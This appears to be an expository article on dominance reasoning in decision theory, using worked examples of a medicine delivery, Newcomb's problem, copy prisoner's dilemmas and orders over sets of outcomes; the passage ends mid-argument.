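# Dominance Reasoning and Choice Under Undetermined Outcomes, for People and Artificial Agents

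## Background: acts, states and outcomes that are not settled

Dominance reasoning is a way of choosing between acts without first deciding how likely their possible outcomes are. Under its core rule, an agent should reject an act if another act does at least as well however things turn out, and does better in at least one possible case. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should fit with her beliefs and values. Moral philosophers also use it when the good an act does depends partly on chance or on other people. The agent is usually a person, but can be a firm or a computer program.

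### The decision table

Suppose Ana has to get a box of medicine to a clinic in town. She can wait at the crossroads for Ben, who drives to town every morning and would take the box. She can also take it to the clinic herself by bus, or post it. Ben knows nothing about the box. He picks freely between the valley road, which passes the crossroads, and the hill road, which does not.

| | Ben takes the valley road | Ben takes the hill road |
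|---|---|---|
| Wait for Ben | Box arrives this morning (10) | Ana waits in vain, box arrives in two days (0) |
| Take the bus | Box arrives this afternoon (6) | Box arrives this afternoon (6) |
| Post the box | Box arrives tomorrow (2) | Box arrives tomorrow (2) |

The rows are acts, the options open to Ana. The columns are states, which Thoma's *Decision Theory* describes as conditions outside the agent's control that matter for what she should do. The states must exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Each cell holds the outcome of one act in one state, and the number in brackets measures how good that outcome is. Formally, an act is a function that assigns one outcome to each state (Denœux, 2019, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*).

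Another person's choice, such as Ben's, can serve as a state because Ana does not control it, but only while it does not respond to her choice. If she could ring him and ask for a lift, his route would depend partly on her, and the table would need redrawing.

### Three reasons an outcome may be unsettled

The table does not show what will happen if Ana waits. That could be because she lacks information, because the future is open, or because the description of her act is too coarse. These explanations call for different remedies, and Hájek (2024) distinguishes them in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*.

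The first case is ignorance. If Ben is already halfway down the valley road, there is a fact about what would happen if Ana waited, and a phone call to Ben's wife would reveal it. Philosophers call the large-scale version of this problem "cluelessness", in which nobody can tell which act would have the best long-run consequences. Because the facts are settled even when the agent doesn't know them, "ought" has a subjective and an objective sense. *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter* (Hare 2011) describes a respectable doctor who hands you pills that, unknown to you, are poisonous. You subjectively ought to take them, but objectively ought to throw them away.

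Things are different if Ben will toss a coin at the fork and the world is indeterministic, meaning that the present and the laws of nature leave more than one future possible. Hájek imagines someone who helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. He thinks it is false that the next coin toss would have landed heads if this person had gone to the pub, and also false that it would have landed tails. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker would call both claims indeterminate. On either view neither claim is true, so even a perfectly informed observer could not say how the coin would have landed.

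A coarse description of an act can leave its outcome unsettled even in a deterministic world. "Take the bus" does not specify which bus. If the 9:10 breaks down and the 9:40 does not, a cell that seemed to hold one outcome holds two, and Ana can repair the table by splitting the row. But some differences are too fine for her to separate this way. "Go to the pub" covers arriving at one millisecond or the next, and Hájek points out that such tiny differences can change which children people later conceive, and with them the rest of history. Nobody can choose to arrive at an exact millisecond, a limitation Hájek calls clumsiness, so a description precise enough to determine one history no longer describes something the agent can decide to do.

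Not everyone accepts that there are three problems here. The philosopher Hilary Greaves holds that, given determinism, there is a fact about which history would follow any act described precisely enough. Others accept such facts without assuming determinism, so they treat open futures and coarse descriptions as further cases of ignorance. Hájek's main objection is that it is hard to see what could make claims about what would happen true. A prediction about a coin toss is tested when the coin lands, but a toss that never happens provides no such test. The dispute doesn't affect Ana's choice, since she faces the same table either way, but it does matter for a theory that defines the right act by what *would* happen.

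Some coarseness is also unavoidable in practice. Thoma draws up a table for deciding whether to spend a year on a boat, with columns for a seaworthy and an unseaworthy boat. She then calls it hopelessly underspecified, because she would value a year without storm damage differently depending on how much money she had. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made such tables standard, wanted states and outcomes to include everything relevant to the agent. He called a problem specified that fully a "grand world" problem. Real agents solve "small world" versions, which lump many detailed possibilities together. The philosopher James Joyce considers this rational to the extent that the agent has good reason to believe the full problem would give the same answer. Thoma is somewhat more permissive, and suggests that saving deliberation may justify an answer that is only close enough.

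### Four levels of information

How far an agent can compare her acts depends on what she knows about the states. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) sorts models of decision making into four families, from those that need the most information to those that need the least.

| Level | What the agent has | What she can compare |
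|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic uncertainty | States, with a probability for each | Average values of acts, weighted by probability |
| Plausibility ordering | States, ranked from more to less plausible | Outcomes in the states that matter most by that ranking |
| Uncertainty without probabilities (their "strict uncertainty") | States alone | Outcomes of two acts in the same state, and the best and worst outcome of each act |
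| Complete ignorance | A set of possible outcomes for each act, and no states | One set of outcomes with another |

A plausibility ordering may show that the valley road is the likelier one without showing by how much. One model of this kind, from 1994, uses only the most plausible states, and under it Ana should wait. She should wait even if a missed delivery meant a patient's death, which is a serious drawback, though the model needs very little information. Other models in the family assume that the agent can measure plausibility and value on a common scale, so the stakes can affect the choice.

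Ben Larbi and colleagues illustrate what is lost between the last two levels with four outcomes, where A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than D. Act *a* yields A in the first state and C in the second, while act *b* yields B in the first and D in the second. Act *a* has the better outcome in both states, which is a reason to prefer it. Without the states, the agent knows only that *a* leads to A or C and *b* leads to B or D. Act *b* might then yield B in just the circumstances in which *a* would yield C, so the reason for preferring *a* no longer holds. An agent is in this position when she can list what an act might lead to but cannot envision the conditions that would lead there.

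Authors use different names for these levels. Denœux uses "ignorance" for the case where the agent knows the possible states but has no probabilities for them, and Ben Larbi and colleagues note that others have called this case "complete ignorance". Economists, following Frank Knight, often say "risk" when the probabilities are known and "uncertainty" when they are not.

### Utility and expected utility

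The numbers in Ana's table are utilities. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that better outcomes get higher numbers. If it does only that, it is ordinal, and averages of its values are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why with two 50-50 gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 (average 3) and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 (average 2.5). Changing the top outcome's number from 5 to 10 keeps the ranking of the outcomes the same, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

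Averaging needs an interval scale, on which the distances between numbers carry information as well as their order. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, constructed one from preferences about gambles. Suppose the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 10. If Ana finds an afternoon delivery exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, the delivery's utility is 6. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature.

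The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities over the states, each weighted by the probability of that state:

$$EU(A) = \sum_j p(S_j) \cdot u(A, S_j)$$

Here $p(S_j)$ is the probability of state $S_j$ and $u(A, S_j)$ is the utility of the outcome of act $A$ in that state. Suppose Ana gives the valley road a probability of 0.7. Waiting then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, compared with 6 for the bus and 2 for the post. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox view, she should wait.

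The advice depends on the estimate of 0.7. At any probability below 0.6, the bus has the higher expected utility, and Ana may have no basis for saying whether the probability is above or below 0.6. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich describes a graduate deciding whether to enter medical school who cannot put exact numbers on her chance of succeeding or on the appeal of a physician's life. He argues that even an ideal reasoner could be unable to assign exact numbers here, since reflection cannot make up for missing evidence or experience. The principle of maximizing expected utility does not cover her problem.

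### Partial orders, incomparability and sets of acceptable acts

Ana can still compare her acts state by state without probabilities. One act counts as at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. By this test, the bus is better than the post. The test doesn't rank waiting against the bus, because waiting is better if Ben takes the valley road and worse if he takes the hill road.

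A relation like this one is a partial order (strictly, a partial preorder, since it can rank two different acts as equal). It is reflexive (every act is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if *a* is at least as good as *b*, and *b* as *c*, then *a* is at least as good as *c*). It is not complete, because some pairs are incomparable, meaning that neither act is at least as good as the other. Incomparability differs from a tie because a small improvement to one act would break a tie but can leave two acts incomparable. If waiting and the bus were equally good, a slightly faster bus would be better than waiting. But if the bus rises from 6 to 7 in both columns, the two acts remain incomparable.

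Missing information is one source of incomparability, and the values themselves may be another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Whether rationality requires complete preferences depends on what a preference is. If it is just a disposition to choose, the agent's preferences are complete because she will end up choosing something. If it is a judgment that one option is better, she may have no such judgment, and many philosophers hold that rationality does not require her to form one. A mathematical drawback of incomplete preferences over acts is that no utility function can represent them, as *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) notes.

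In a partial order, the best act can be defined in two ways. Denœux calls an act greatest if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other act is strictly preferred to it. Under the column-by-column test, Ana's table has no greatest act but two maximal ones, waiting and the bus. So a decision rule cannot always return a single act. Ben Larbi and colleagues define a decision criterion as a function that selects a subset of acceptable acts from any set of available ones.

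Such a subset does not distinguish acts that are tied from acts that cannot be compared. The set containing waiting and the bus is the same whether Ana judges them equal or cannot compare them. Denœux shows how to rebuild a preference relation from the subset by treating all the chosen acts as tied. This is convenient, but it also counts acts as tied when Ana cannot compare them.

### Why theories of right action need a rule for unsettled outcomes

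Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative open to the agent has better consequences. A past promise or a kind motive bears on rightness only through the difference it makes to those consequences.

Act utilitarianism is the version of act consequentialism on which the best consequences are those with the most overall well-being, summed across all creatures, wherever and whenever they live.

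*Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston 2014) applies the utilitarian theory by pairing each available act with the world that would result from it and ranking those worlds by overall well-being. An act is right if no other act's world ranks higher. If the numbers in Ana's table measure overall well-being, this procedure can't be completed for the first row, because waiting leads to a world worth 10 or a world worth 0, and the definition doesn't specify which to rank. The bus is worth 6, so waiting ranks above it in one case and below it in the other. Eggleston leaves open whether to count an act's actual effects or those the agent could reasonably have expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* likewise treats the appeal to actual consequences as a separate claim that a consequentialist may drop.

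If Ben has already chosen his road, a theory of actual consequences does give a verdict, though Ana cannot discover it. If his choice is still open, Hájek argues, there may be no verdict. His example is a psychopath who is about to wire a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that heads destroys the world. It is not true that billions would die if he did it, because the coin might land tails. A theory based only on what *would* happen therefore leaves out what makes the act so plainly wrong.

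Hájek's preferred repair is to compare acts by expected value, weighting each possible outcome by its chance given the act. This gives the correct verdict that wiring up the device is terrible. A coarsely described act is also more likely to have definite chances than a definite outcome, since a fair coin has the same chance of heads however high somebody tosses it. The repair requires these chances to exist. Hájek assumes that they are abundant, and adds that the theory needs only comparisons between them, not exact numbers. Even if he is right, an agent in Ana's position may not know the chances, and her evidence may not supply a substitute.

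Dominance reasoning doesn't require probabilities, so it appeals to people who want a theory of right action for cases where the outcome is not settled. In *Agency and Obligation* (1996), the philosopher John Horty adapted a dominance ordering from the decision-theoretic study of choice under uncertainty into an account of what an agent ought to do when the future is open.

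## Comparing acts state by state

Ana does better by taking the bus than by posting the box, whichever road Ben takes. Decision theorists distinguish three strengths of this relation between two acts, *a* and *b*.

- Weak dominance: *a* is at least as good as *b* in every state.
- Strict dominance: *a* is at least as good as *b* in every state and better in at least one.
- Everywhere-strict dominance: *a* is better than *b* in every state.

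Statewise dominance, also called simply dominance, is the strict version. Another option for Ana shows how the three versions differ. Suppose the bus also stops at the crossroads shortly after Ben would have passed, so she can wait for Ben and board the bus if he does not appear. This plan is worth 10 if Ben takes the valley road and 6 if he takes the hill road.

| Comparison | Valley road | Hill road | Weak | Strict | Everywhere-strict |
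|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then bus, against post | 10 against 2 | 6 against 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wait, then bus, against bus | 10 against 6 | 6 against 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bus from one stop, against the same bus from another | 6 against 6 | 6 against 6 | Yes | No | No |
| Wait, against bus | 10 against 6 | 0 against 6 | No | No | No |

The names differ between fields. Game theorists say that one act "weakly dominates" another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, and "strictly dominates" it if it does better in every state. Horty, in *Perspectival Act Utilitarianism* (2011), uses "strongly dominates" for a relation that needs only one state in which the act does better.

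The new plan dominates both waiting and the bus, the two undominated acts in Ana's original table. So adding an option can make an undominated act dominated without changing that act's outcomes. A finite set of acts always has at least one undominated act, because dominance is transitive and no act dominates itself. In an infinite set, every act can be dominated. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, imagines someone free to choose any income below $100,000 a year. If fractions of a penny count, every income she could choose is worse than another she could choose.

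Ordinal utilities are enough for these comparisons, because Ana ranks outcomes only within each column. The formula for expected utility shows why she can also do without probabilities. If the probabilities of the states are the same under both acts, the difference in expected utility is

$$EU(a) - EU(b) = \sum_j p(S_j)\,[u(a,S_j) - u(b,S_j)]$$

When *a* weakly dominates *b*, no term in this sum is negative. When the dominance is everywhere-strict, the sum is positive whatever the probabilities. With strict dominance alone, the sum could be zero, because Ana might give zero probability to every state in which *a* does better.

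### The sure-thing principle

In a 1951 paper that Horty quotes, Savage called dominance the "one unquestionably appropriate criterion for preferring some act to some others". Horty treats that passage as an early statement of what Savage named the sure-thing principle in 1954. The two principles are closely related, but each can guide a choice in some cases where the other can't.

Savage introduced the principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, so he buys without knowing who will win. In general, if a person would not prefer *f* to *g* either knowing that an event *B* had occurred or knowing that it had not, then she does not prefer *f* to *g*. If she would also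 definitely prefer *g* in one of the two cases, and does not consider that case virtually impossible, then she prefers *g* overall.

The businessman compares his preferences given each election result, but an election result is not a fully described state. A Republican victory still leaves open whether property prices will rise. Similarly, the weather doesn't settle which road Ben takes. Suppose Ana thinks he takes the valley road with probability 0.8 on wet days and 0.65 on dry ones. Waiting then has an expected utility of 8 if it is wet and 6.5 if it is dry, against 6 for the bus in both cases. By sure-thing reasoning, she should wait without checking the weather. But waiting does not dominate the bus, because Ben might take the hill road in either weather.

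An agent can also respect dominance but violate the principle, for example by judging each act by its worst possible outcome. Suppose that on a wet day *f* yields 0 or 10 and *g* yields 4 for certain, while on a dry day both yield 5. She prefers *g*, because its worst outcome is 4 and the worst outcome of *f* is 0. If the dry-day outcome of both acts drops from 5 to 0, both have a worst outcome of 0, and her preference disappears. She never ranks an act below one that it dominates, but her ranking of *f* and *g* depends on the dry-day outcome, which is the same for both.

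Savage ruled out such preferences with a postulate he called P2. If two acts have the same outcomes outside *B*, then changing those shared outcomes must not affect which act the person prefers. He used P2 instead of the sure-thing principle because the principle is stated in terms of what a person knows, and his theory did not define knowledge. P2 let him define "prefers *g* given *B*" without that concept, as preferring *g* to the other act when both are modified to have the same outcomes outside *B*.

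Dominance then follows if we add another postulate, P3, that learning an event has occurred never changes which of two outcomes is better. We can divide the states into events within which each act has a single outcome. P3 implies that the act with the better outcome in an event is preferable given that event. Applying P2 to each event in turn shows that an act whose outcome is at least as good in every event is at least as good overall.

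P3 is plausible only if the outcomes are described fully enough. In Savage's example of how it can seem to fail, a person going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. She prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage answers that the relevant outcomes are things like a refreshing swim, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while one's friends are in the water, rather than owning a bathing suit. If an agent lists the outcome of buying the suit as "own the suit" in every state, buying the suit will wrongly appear to dominate buying the racket.

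Savage also assumed that a person can rank any two acts. He considered allowing incomparable acts but guessed that this would prove "a blind alley", losing much of the theory's power and adding little realism. So he treated dominance as one consequence of a complete ranking, and a theory that relies on dominance alone lacks the rest of that ranking.

### When the act influences the state

A student would rather not study for an exam. She sets up a table with passing and failing as the states, and gives the free evenings a value of 2.

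| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 0 |
| Do not study | 10 | 2 |

Not studying is better by 2 in both columns, so it appears to dominate, but the argument is bad because studying affects whether she passes. If her chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.3 without, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and not studying has 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. The earlier formula for the difference doesn't apply here because it used the same probabilities for both acts.

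She can repair the table by choosing states that her studying does not influence. Assume that study never makes her fail.

| | Would pass either way | Would pass only with study | Would fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Do not study | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Neither act dominates now. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the three states, the expected utilities are again 7.2 and 4.4. The repair assumes there is a fact about whether she would pass if she studied, and another about whether she would pass if she did not. Someone who shares Hájek's doubts about such facts would have to put chances of passing in the columns instead.

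The sure-thing principle needs the same restriction. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with a counterexample that changes Savage's presidential election to a mayoral one. The businessman believes that buying the property would improve the Democratic candidate's chances, and that this candidate would be a disaster for the city whether he buys or not. Buying is a good deal once the result is known, whoever has won, but it could be a terrible deal before the election because it makes the Democrat more likely to win.

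Influence on the states can be harder to spot, as in a betting game that the mathematician Colin Blyth devised and Pearl explains. Suppose a hospital's records contain these recovery rates:

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 30% of 90 patients | 90% of 10 patients | 36% |
| Untreated | 20% of 10 patients | 80% of 90 patients | 74% |

You can bet a dollar that a randomly drawn treated patient recovered, or that a randomly drawn untreated patient did. The bet on a treated patient is better whether the patient drawn is a severe case or a mild one, but the bet on an untreated patient wins about twice as often overall. The chance of drawing a severe case is 90% if you bet on a treated patient and 10% if you bet on an untreated one, so the state "the patient drawn is a severe case" is not independent of your act.

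Jeffrey's remedy was to apply the principle only where the states are independent of the acts, in the sense that the act makes no difference to their probability. Pearl considers this an overkill. People of one sex may be likelier to seek a treatment, for example, without the treatment having any effect on anyone's sex. He therefore excludes only causal influence, and requires that

$$P(B \mid do(f)) = P(B \mid do(g))$$

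where *do(f)* means that the agent performs *f*, as opposed to someone merely observing that *f* has happened. Under this condition the two expected utilities are averages with identical weights, and the principle follows. Jeffrey and Pearl agree about the exam and the mayor. They disagree about states that are correlated with an act but not caused by it.

### Newcomb's problem and the copy

The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take only the opaque box or both. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the term "Newcomblike" for any problem in which an act provides evidence about the world beyond what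 it causes.

| | Predicted: opaque box only | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

On the causal reading of the independence condition, the prediction is a legitimate state because nothing you do now can change what is in the box. Taking both boxes is then dominant, because it yields $1,000 more whatever was predicted. On the evidential reading, the prediction is not a legitimate state because your choice is strong evidence about it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and dollars are treated as utilities, the expected payoff is $990,000 given that you take only the opaque box and $11,000 given that you take both. The evidential reasoner therefore takes only the opaque box, and would do so for any accuracy above 50.05%.

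The best argument for the causal reading is that the money is already there or it isn't. A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted you to be rich would tell you to take both boxes whatever she saw. Causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by what the act would bring about, began as an attempt to make this reasoning precise, according to *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009). The paper also presents the kind of example in which intuition most favours the causal side. In it, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but the two are correlated, as they would be if one gene caused both the disease and the urge to smoke. The evidential expected utility is −19 for smoking and −2 for not smoking. These figures would follow if, for example, cancer had a utility of −100, smoking had a utility of 1, and cancer struck 20% of smokers and 2% of others. People who abstained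 would then give up a pleasure for good news about their genes, with no effect on their health.

Evidential theorists have an answer to the smoking case. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes a defence by the philosopher Ellery Eells, in which the common cause affects an agent's act through her beliefs and desires. If she can tell that she has the urge to smoke, the urge is already evidence of the disease and smoking adds no more, so the evidential reasoner smokes too. Eells thought that similar reasoning would lead her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. His defence reconciles evidential and causal decision theory only if the common cause never works by changing the agent's decision rule, and Eells assumed that it could not. That assumption is reasonable for a gene that produces cravings, but much less so for a predictor who studies how people decide, because knowing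 your own urges would not tell you everything the predictor had found out.

The best argument for the evidential reading is that, if you trust the predictor's record, you should be nearly certain to leave with $1,000 if you take both boxes and $1 million if you take one. A bystander with the same evidence would bet the same way. It seems odd to prefer an act while expecting to be much poorer if you choose it. The causal theorist replies that the predictor has rewarded people for being predictable one-boxers. Those who took both boxes and found one empty never had a chance at the million, and would have got nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

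A prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself makes the evidential argument harder to dismiss. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In this version, the other player shares your character, memories, information and way of reasoning.

| Your payoff | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

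Defecting is better by 1 in each column, just as taking both boxes was better by $1,000. Your choice has no causal effect on the copy. But if the copy is exact and the reasoning is deterministic, you will both do the same thing, so you will each get 3 or each get 1, and the 4 that makes defection look attractive can't occur. If the copy is less perfect and its choice matches yours with probability *r*, cooperating has an evidential expected value of 3*r* and defecting has 4 − 3*r*, so cooperating is better when *r* exceeds two thirds.

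*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent who chooses as if she were settling what her decision procedure outputs wherever it runs or someone predicts it. She therefore takes one box and cooperates with her copy, but she smokes, since cancer does not depend on her decision procedure. The paper argues that what counts as dominance depends on how you imagine what would happen under a different act. Taking both boxes dominates if you hold the contents of the box fixed, but switching from one box to two makes you poorer if you hold the predictor's accuracy fixed. The paper concludes that dominance is not a neutral test between decision theories, and it favors judging them by how much utility their followers get.

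In discussing evidential theory, the paper uses "dominance" loosely, for any act with a higher conditional expected value, without comparing states. Its conclusion about Newcomb's problem still seems right. Anyone who argues from dominance to taking both boxes has already assumed that the prediction counts as independent of the choice, which the other side denies. The proposed replacement is not neutral either, because a causal theorist does not accept that the richer agents chose better from the options they had.

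### When the states are other people's choices

In theories like Horty's, the states an agent faces are the possible choices of everyone else. To secure the independence of these choices, Horty's account of agency in branching time has the agents choose simultaneously. This excludes causal influence but not correlation, since the copy might choose at the same moment as you.

Unlike coins and the weather, other agents have preferences, and knowing those preferences can sometimes let an agent rule out a state. In a variant of the example with Ana's original three options, Ben chooses his road at the same moment as Ana chooses her act. Each knows the other's options and how the other values them. Ben cares only about an easy drive. The valley road is worth 5 to him and the hill road 4, but if Ana posts the box, he will be stuck behind the post van on the valley road, reducing its value to 3.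 Each cell gives Ana's utility first and Ben's second.

| | Valley road | Hill road |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for Ben | 10, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Take the bus | 6, 5 | 6, 4 |
| Post the box | 2, 3 | 2, 4 |

At the start, neither of Ben's roads dominates the other, and for Ana, neither waiting nor the bus dominates the other. But the bus dominates the post, so we can delete the bottom row. In the remaining table, the valley road is better for Ben whatever Ana does, so we can delete the hill road. Ana now compares 10 for waiting with 6 for the bus, and waits. This procedure is called the iterated elimination of dominated strategies. In a game like this one, a strategy is just an act.

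Each deletion needs a stronger assumption than the one before it. Removing the post assumes only that Ana will not choose a dominated act. Removing the hill road assumes that Ben is rational in the same way and believes that Ana is. For Ana to rely on that deletion, she must believe that Ben is rational and that he believes she is. Longer eliminations require further beliefs about beliefs. Game theorists usually cover eliminations of every length by assuming common belief in rationality, which means that everyone believes everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on.

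Ana's conclusion is therefore less secure than a direct appeal to dominance. If she is wrong about Ben's reasoning and he takes the hill road, she gets 0 instead of the 6 she would have got from the bus. The bus has the higher expected utility if she puts the chance that Ben takes the valley road below 0.6.

In a finite game, the order in which we delete acts that are worse in every state doesn't affect the final result. An act that is worse than another in every column is still worse in every column that remains after some are deleted. If the act that dominated it has also been deleted, whatever dominated that act also dominates this one. The order can matter when we delete acts using strict dominance that is not everywhere-strict, which game theorists call "weak dominance". In the following game, Rosa chooses a row and Carl chooses a column, and Rosa's utility is listed first.

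| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle dominates both Top and Bottom for Rosa, though it ties with each of them in one column. If she deletes Top first, Right dominates Left for Carl, and once Left is gone Rosa gets 2 from either remaining row. If she deletes Bottom first, Left dominates Right for Carl, and once Right is gone Rosa gets 1 from either remaining row. Her payoff therefore depends on which dominated row she deletes first. If she deletes Top and Bottom together, Carl is indifferent between his columns, and Rosa could get either 1 or 2.

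The trouble comes from treating a state as possible at one step and impossible at the next. Top is worse than Middle only if Carl plays Right, so Rosa has a reason to reject Top only if she thinks he might play Right. But if she deletes Bottom first, she then deletes Right, and with it her only reason to prefer Middle to Top. Savage's proviso about virtually impossible events applies here too, since an act's better outcome in a state Rosa has ruled out gives her no reason to prefer that act.

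## Comparing acts known only by their possible outcomes

Dominance compares acts state by state, so it requires a list of states. Suppose two courier firms offer to deliver Ana's box. Firm *a* delivers either this morning or tomorrow, and firm *b* delivers either this afternoon or in two days. Neither explains what the time depends on, so Ana has no list of states. She knows only a set-valued outcome for each firm, meaning a set of possible outcomes with no indication of which will occur.

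This is the stateless version of the earlier example from Ben Larbi and colleagues. Firm *a* leads to A or C and firm *b* leads to B or D, with A the best outcome and D the worst. Firm *a* dominates if traffic delays both firms on the same days, but not if *a* is late on exactly the days when *b* is on time. Ana can't tell which is the case.

An agent may also know which outcomes of different acts can occur together. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) considers a "residual" state in which the agent does not know how well each act would do. It assigns one set of possibilities to all the acts jointly, instead of a separate set to each act. If Ana knows that the two firms' outcomes will be either A and B or C and D, then *a* is better in both cases and she can reason by dominance again. Two separate sets would not include the information about which outcomes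 occur together.

### Two orders on sets

With only the separate sets, Ana needs a way to rank one set against another. There are two natural candidates.

- Every-member order: X is at least as good as Y if every member of X is at least as good as every member of Y.
- Extremes order: X is at least as good as Y if the worst member of X is at least as good as the worst member of Y, and the best member of X is at least as good as the best member of Y.

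The every-member order leaves the two firms incomparable, because C is worse than B and D is worse than A. The extremes order ranks *a* higher, because C is better than D and A is better than B. The table adds comparisons that use the utilities from Ana's original problem.

| Sets compared | Every-member order | Extremes order |
|---|---|---|
| Bus {6} and post {2} | Bus is better | Bus is better |
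| Firm *a* {A, C} and firm *b* {B, D} | Incomparable | *a* is better |
| Waiting {10, 0} and bus {6} | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| {10, 6, 0} and {10, 2, 0} | Incomparable | Equally good |

The two orders rest on different assumptions about the missing states. The every-member order ranks *a* at least as high as *b* only if *a* would weakly dominate *b* however their outcomes lined up with the states. The extremes order requires only that *a* would weakly dominate *b* under some way of lining them up. Suppose the worst outcome of *a* is at least as good as the worst of *b*, and the best of *a* is at least as good as the best of *b*. We can then pair every outcome of *a* with the worst outcome of *b*, and every outcome of *b* with the best outcome of *a*. In each pair, the outcome of *a* is at least as good as that of *b*, so treating each pair as a state gives a table in which *a* weakly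 dominates *b*.

The every-member order is very safe, but it ranks few pairs. It does not rank two firms as equal when each might deliver either this morning or tomorrow, because one might be late when the other is on time. The extremes order ranks more pairs, but it needs further justification, since the favourable line-up of outcomes may not be the real one. In its favour, when it ranks firm *a* above firm *b*, *a* might dominate *b*, but *b* could not dominate *a*.

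### Why only the worst and best outcomes count

A more systematic justification goes back to the economists Leonid Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow. Hurwicz circulated a first version in 1951, and Arrow helped him to tidy it up, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, described an agent who has no information that distinguishes any state from the others, and they did not presuppose a fixed list of states. Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Basic Utility Theory for Belief Functions*, restate their conditions without requiring that all acts be comparable:

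- Reflexivity and transitivity, as for any partial order.
- Weak dominance: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Symmetry: relabelling the states makes no difference.
- Duplication: merging states in which an act has the same outcome, or splitting a state into several, makes no difference.

Together these conditions make intermediate outcomes irrelevant. Consider an act that yields 10, 6 and 0 in three states. By weak dominance, it is at least as good as an act that yields 10, 0 and 0, and no better than one that yields 10, 10 and 0. By duplication, both of those acts are exactly as good as an act that yields 10 in one state and 0 in another. The original act is therefore exactly as good as that two-state act, and the 6 has no effect.

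Symmetry then allows Ana to line up the two firms' outcomes so that *a* is better in both states, and weak dominance ranks *a* at least as high as *b*. In general, Zhou and colleagues derive the extremes order:

$$X \succeq Y \iff \min X \ge \min Y \ \text{ and } \ \max X \ge \max Y$$

They also prove that no other comparisons follow. Each condition ranks one act at least as high as another only when the first act's worst and best outcomes are both at least as good as the second's, and chaining comparisons preserves this. The first act is strictly better if, in addition, its worst or best outcome is strictly better. Two acts are incomparable when one has the better best outcome and the other the better worst outcome, as with waiting and the bus.

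An agent can combine this order with any probabilities she has. Suppose Ana gives the valley road a probability of 0.7. If Ben takes the hill road, a neighbour might deliver the box this afternoon, but she has no idea how likely that is, so waiting in that state yields the set {0, 6}. The expected utility of waiting is still 7 if the neighbour does not help, and 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 if the neighbour does. The bus yields 6 for certain, so waiting, with the set {7, 8.8}, ranks above it. Zhou and colleagues build their theory of utility on expected sets of this kind.

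### The 2010 theorem

Duplication and symmetry are conditions about states, but an agent may be unable to envision any states. Ben Larbi and colleagues therefore chose two axioms stated only in terms of sets of outcomes.

- Axiom α: if some acts become unavailable but at least one acceptable act remains, the acceptable acts are exactly the previously acceptable ones that remain.
- Axiom β: if every outcome of one act is at least as good as every outcome of another, then adding the same outcome to both leaves the first act at least as good as the second.

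Axiom β requires only that rankings given by the every-member order still hold when the same outcome is added to both sets. Applying it twice is enough to rank the courier firms. C is better than D, so adding B to both makes {B, C} at least as good as {B, D}. A is better than B, so adding C to both makes {A, C} at least as good as {B, C}. By transitivity, which α supplies, {A, C} is at least as good as {B, D}.

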